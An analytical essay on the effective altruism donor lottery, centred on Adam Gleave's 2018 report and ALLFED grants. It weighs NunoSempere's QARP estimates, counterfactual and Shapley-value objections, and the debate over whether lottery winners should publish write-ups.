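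Even a grant that clearly changed its recipient may have done less good overall than it seems. Misha_Yagudin, another commenter on the post, objected that the $100,000 would have gone to charity anyway. If a different ticket had won, someone else would have given the money away, probably with nothing for ALLFED. The whole $70,000 depended on Gleave for ALLFED, but the good he added overall was only the difference between what the money did there and what it would have done at the charities another winner picked. NunoSempere replied that he had already divided the credit among the people involved to avoid counting it twice. That gives each person's share of a result, but a donor deciding whether to copy Gleave also needs to know what the money would have done elsewhere.

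## Outside judgements of the grants and of the report

In 2021 NunoSempere tried to quantify the value of each of the first ten posts to win the EA Forum Prize, including Gleave's report. He spent 10 to 30 hours in total and told readers not to take the results too seriously, but he wrote down his inputs so that readers could see which ones mattered and dispute them.

### The grants measured in research papers

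His unit is the quality-adjusted research paper, or QARP. A particularly valuable paper, such as *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is worth one QARP. A good blog post is worth a thousandth of that, or one mQARP, an excellent blog post about 10 mQARPs, and a fairly valuable paper about 100 mQARPs. Foundational works such as Claude Shannon's paper on information theory are at the top of the scale, worth 1,000 QARPs or more.

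Each step on the scale is about a factor of ten, so placing something one step off changes its estimated value about tenfold. A commenter, jimrandomh, thought the paper chosen to illustrate 100 mQARPs belonged one step up, noting that an earlier version had won a $5,000 prize. The scale also doesn't account for differences between causes, so a fairly valuable paper on wild animals counts the same as one on AI. Readers who think one field matters 20 times as much as the other have to adjust for that themselves.

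NunoSempere gave 80% intervals, meaning ranges that he thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value.

| What he evaluated | 80% interval | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The four grants | 500 mQARPs to 4 QARPs | The work of the researchers the money could pay for, plus a gain in status for ALLFED |
| Gleave winning instead of another entrant | -50 to 500 mQARPs | An educated guess about Gleave and the other entrants |
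| The write-up | 50 to 250 mQARPs | Its influence on later winners and on ALLFED's reputation |

For the grants, he combined assumed salaries of $20,000 to $40,000 a year with an output of 10 to 50 mQARPs per researcher per month. At the middle values, $100,000 pays for 40 months of work, worth 1,200 mQARPs. He then multiplied by 0.3 to 0.5, because the recipients also deserved credit, which leaves about 480 mQARPs. Even the most favorable values (60 months at 50 mQARPs, with half the credit) give only 1.5 QARPs, well short of 4. The rest presumably comes from ALLFED's gain in status, which is the hardest part to check.

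The monthly output is also a weak input. NunoSempere estimated it by picturing an employee's month and asking how surprised he would be by various results. When he worked backwards from the papers and budget of an established AI safety organization, he got 2 to 15 mQARPs per person per month. Using the middle of that range would cut the 480 to about 136. He thought ALLFED might have been about five times as productive while it was starting to grow, or his estimates might be off. The second seems more likely, since he had counted the AI safety organization's papers but only imagined ALLFED's.

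NunoSempere based his interval for Gleave's win on little more than an impression. He recognized some of the other entrants, considered them intelligent and savvy, and at first wouldn't have paid much to have Gleave win again. He became more positive when he learned that Gleave had joined the Long-Term Future Fund. He reasoned that the bottom of the interval could be above zero only if Gleave was in the top 20% of entrants. That threshold should be the top 10%, since an 80% interval normally leaves out 10% at each end, so he had more reason to include negative values than he thought.

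He expected most of the write-up's value to come later, partly because it had made such reports "a thing". In *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 1* (2020), which explains the first grants from a $500,000 pot, the next winner borrowed some of the structure of Gleave's report and thanked him for his example. But according to *Donor lotteries aren't worth the effort*, posted in February 2025, no winner of a later lottery had published a write-up.

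### Whether the money would have gone to charity anyway

Misha_Yagudin objected that the $100,000 would have gone to charity anyway. NunoSempere's reply relied on the multiplier of 0.3 to 0.5, an approximate Shapley value.

A Shapley value is what a participant adds to the result, averaged over every order in which the participants could join. Suppose the lottery's donors would do 60 units of good by giving their money away without much research, and 100 units if a winner researched where to give it. If the donors come first, they add 60 and the winner adds 40. If the winner comes first, he adds nothing, because there is no money to direct, and the donors add all 100. The Shapley values are therefore 80 for the donors and 20 for the winner.

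NunoSempere's shortcut was to divide the counterfactual impact (the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise) by the number of people it depended on. This gives the winner 40 / 2 = 20, which is correct, but it gives the donors 100 / 2 = 50, so the shares add up to 70 instead of 100. They would add up to 100 only if the donors' money would have done no good without the winner.

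Yagudin made the same point with a general formula. If giving without much research does a fraction X as much good as giving with it, the winner's share of the total is (1 - X) / 2. A share of 0.3 to 0.5 then implies that X is between 0 and 0.4, which means research makes a donation at least two and a half times as good. NunoSempere denied assuming this and said he was only dividing up the total.

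Yagudin was right, because NunoSempere had applied the multiplier to everything the researchers would produce instead of the difference Gleave's choice made. If unresearched giving is 80% as good as researched giving, the winner's share is 10%, and this part of the estimate shrinks by a factor of three to five.

NunoSempere's own reasoning also counts against him. He wasn't worried that Gleave's grants might have displaced other donors' money, because those donors had probably given it to good enough uses elsewhere. But if other donors choose well enough, another lottery winner would have too, and most of the good done by the $100,000 would have happened without Gleave.

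One could read the first interval as credit for the donors and the winner together, in which case there is less to subtract. On that reading, the interval has little to do with how well Gleave chose. The second interval does compare him with another winner, and its upper end, 500 mQARPs, is the lower end of the first.

Yagudin also noted that counting each of the roughly 30 people who entered that year's two lotteries would lower the multiplier to between 3% and 10%. He didn't recommend this, because if 100,000 people each put in a dollar and the winner funded something spectacular, dividing the credit equally would make the whole lottery look less valuable than an average forum comment.

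He preferred to ask three separate questions: what a lottery adds by making research worthwhile, how Gleave's grants compared with a typical winner's, and what side effects followed, such as Gleave becoming a grantmaker. Separating the questions is more useful to someone deciding whether to enter, who mostly needs the answer to the first.

Yagudin was also puzzled that the grants were estimated to be five to ten times as valuable as Larks's 2018 review of AI safety charities, which NunoSempere thought had moved between $100,000 and $1 million. NunoSempere agreed that this was weird. He had given Larks only a third of the credit, and giving Larks all of it raised the review's estimated value to between 100 mQARPs and 2 QARPs. He attributed the remaining gap to the recipients' youth, the high cost of AI safety papers and further error.

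### Whether promoting ALLFED could have done harm

NunoSempere had written that it was hard to see how the write-up could have had a negative effect. MichaelA, who gave to ALLFED himself, suggested several ways it could have. People who donated to ALLFED, volunteered for it or took a job there because of the report might otherwise have done something better. If catastrophic risk researchers talked about ALLFED more, outsiders put off by its confident numbers might think less of the whole field. Some people might also find it callous to plan for the aftermath of a disaster instead of trying to prevent it.

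MichaelA thought substantial harm of this kind was unlikely. His own 80% interval for the write-up probably wouldn't have included a negative total, but his 95% interval would have. He argued that public discussion among careful people tends to improve their beliefs, and that anyone who thought Gleave was wrong about ALLFED could have replied.

The first of these harms is the most serious because it can happen without any scandal or backlash. Someone who spends three years at ALLFED can't spend them working elsewhere, and the loss of that other work would never show up in ALLFED's results.

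On 24 May 2021 NunoSempere listed three mistakes that commenters had found in his ten evaluations. One was that he had probably underestimated how much harm the lottery report could have done. He called the resulting error rate of about 30% "quite brutal" and said the true rate could be higher. The list didn't include Yagudin's objection about where the $100,000 would otherwise have gone, although that objection affects the estimate more.

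### The case for publishing

In *EA Forum Prize*, Gertler (2018) announced that Gleave's report had won third place and $250 in the November 2018 prize, after a runoff to settle a three-way tie. He praised Gleave for using brief access to an organization's resources to collect and share information. He also liked the report's openness about its limits and noted that its metrics would make a follow-up possible. Seven voters chose the winners within about a month of the report's publication, so they could judge its quality but not the results of the grants.

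*Should donor lottery winners write reports?* started from its writer's fear that having to match Gleave's report would put people off entering donor lotteries. The writer was about to enter one and didn't relish the prospect. To check, the writer built a rough model of the effects of reports. In the model, winners who expect to publish choose more carefully and readers make better donations, but some people give directly instead of entering, and their money does less good.

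In the model, the benefits were about 300 times the cost. They exceeded the cost even without the effect on readers, but most of the total came from that effect, because small donors in effective altruism together give far more than a lottery pot. The writer had only a rough estimate of how much they give. The model also left out growth, so it would not include the main harm if the expectation of a report kept lotteries small for years.

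Denise Melchin, one of the seven prize voters, then raised a problem with the larger benefit. People give extra weight to the views of large donors, which is reasonable when those donors have years of practice. A lottery winner has a large sum to donate but lacks that practice, so readers may trust the winner too much.

Suppose small donors give $10 million a year and a report changes the value of their giving by 0.1%. The change is a gain of $10,000 if the report improves their choices and a loss of $10,000 if it misleads them. The size of the audience makes the effect large but does not determine whether it is good or bad, so even a ratio of 300 to 1 does not answer Melchin. The writer accepted the point and became "pretty uncertain" whether reports do good. Commenters replied that readers would discount a winner's opinion at least somewhat, and that winners investigate more deeply than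 they otherwise would.

Some people did hesitate to enter. One commenter on the model became nervous about having to do "all the work that Adam did", and another, responding to the 2018-19 winner's report, had heard the same worry from several people. Giving What We Can now encourages winners to write up their decisions and offers to publish the write-ups anonymously. It publishes the grant recommendations regardless. Anonymity helps people who dislike scrutiny, but writing the report is just as much work, and Melchin's problem gets worse if readers can't find out how much experience the winner has.

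### Whether publicity pushes winners toward safe choices

The commenter who thought winners could do two to ten times as much good with projects that institutions wouldn't fund feared that Gleave's example would steer them away from such projects. Another participant considered a case where, without pressure to publish, half of winners make good grants that only they can justify and the other half make worthless ones. If the good grants do twice as much good as grants that could be defended in public, the average is the same as if every winner made a defensible grant. If they do ten times as much, the average is five times as high, and winners could waste 90% of the money and still do as much good as with defensible grants. This assumes that bad grants do no harm, but the participant thought well-funded blunders could damage the movement's reputation.

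Tim Telleen-Lawton, who won the first donor lottery, had contributed $5,050 of the $45,650 pot, which gave him an 11% chance. He worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking, and in October 2017 he taught at two workshops near Prague that the Czech Association for Effective Altruism had organized. In a comment under *Donor lottery details*, he explained that he was impressed by how the association's leaders handled venues, food and transport for about 40 people at a time, and that he thought they knew few potential funders. The group's nearly full-time director had just left for a paid job. He gave the group $25,000, mostly to pay for a year of staff time.

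In *Donor Lottery Debrief*, posted in August 2020, Telleen-Lawton estimated that without the gift, the group would have needed at least eight more months to hire its first full-time employee. He based the estimate on conversations with Jan Kulveit, one of the group's leaders, who had a reason to value the gift. The group used the time it saved to win larger grants and help organize a summer school on AI safety.

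The remaining $23,500 went to Epidemic Forecasting, a new project to help governments respond to COVID-19. A colleague told Gleave about it in April 2020. He thought it would probably achieve nothing, but that the small chance of improving pandemic policy was worth the money. Institutional funders might have taken much longer to decide, and the project's organisers needed to know immediately how many forecasters and engineers they could hire. By August the project had produced some research, and drug companies had shortlisted it to help design vaccine trials.

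Both grants fit the commenter's description, since the recipients were small and Telleen-Lawton found them through people he knew and trusted. He still published his reasons for both, and for the Czech group he also posted the audio of an interview. He made the Czech grant before Gleave's report existed, so it can't show how he would have reacted to that standard. But it shows that a winner can explain a decision based on personal trust, provided readers accept "I watched these people work" as a reason.

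Telleen-Lawton's grants also don't show that such projects are two to ten times as good, since nobody has compared them with what an institution would have funded. He took more than three years to find projects and give the money away, and believed he had missed at least $5,000 in investment gains by not paying attention to it. He thought his biggest mistake was probably not telling people he was looking for projects.

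Gleave credited much of his success to living among effective altruists in the San Francisco Bay Area. The 2018-19 winner, a trader in Hong Kong, lacked that advantage, and after looking at young organizations found the early results disappointing and felt too far from the movement's centers to judge their staff. The first grants, $165,000 in all, went to the European and Asian branches of the Good Food Institute, an established charity that promotes alternatives to meat, though the winner did use local knowledge to choose between the institute's projects. The winner attributed this cautious choice to a lack of contacts, which would have been as much of a problem without a report to write, though the commenter might blame Gleave's example.

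### Gleave's later grantmaking

Gleave later made grants regularly as a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, a position he says he held from February 2020 to January 2022. NunoSempere and MichaelA both counted this in his favor. It is weak evidence, because the people who chose him may have been impressed by the same report everyone else had read, and they chose him too early to know how the four recipients would fare.

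Gleave later made grants through Manifund, a site that lets selected people distribute charitable budgets. The grants ranged from $1,500 for conference travel to $50,000 for Timaeus, a research group studying how neural networks change during training. All supported work on AI safety, his own field. Several went to people he had supervised or advised, and he disclosed these connections and his doubts about the projects.

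This is closer to Telleen-Lawton's way of giving than to the approach in the 2018 report, though Gleave still published his reasons. In his note on Timaeus, he also addressed Melchin's worry, writing that he hadn't had time to evaluate the group's research in depth and didn't want other people to defer to him on it.
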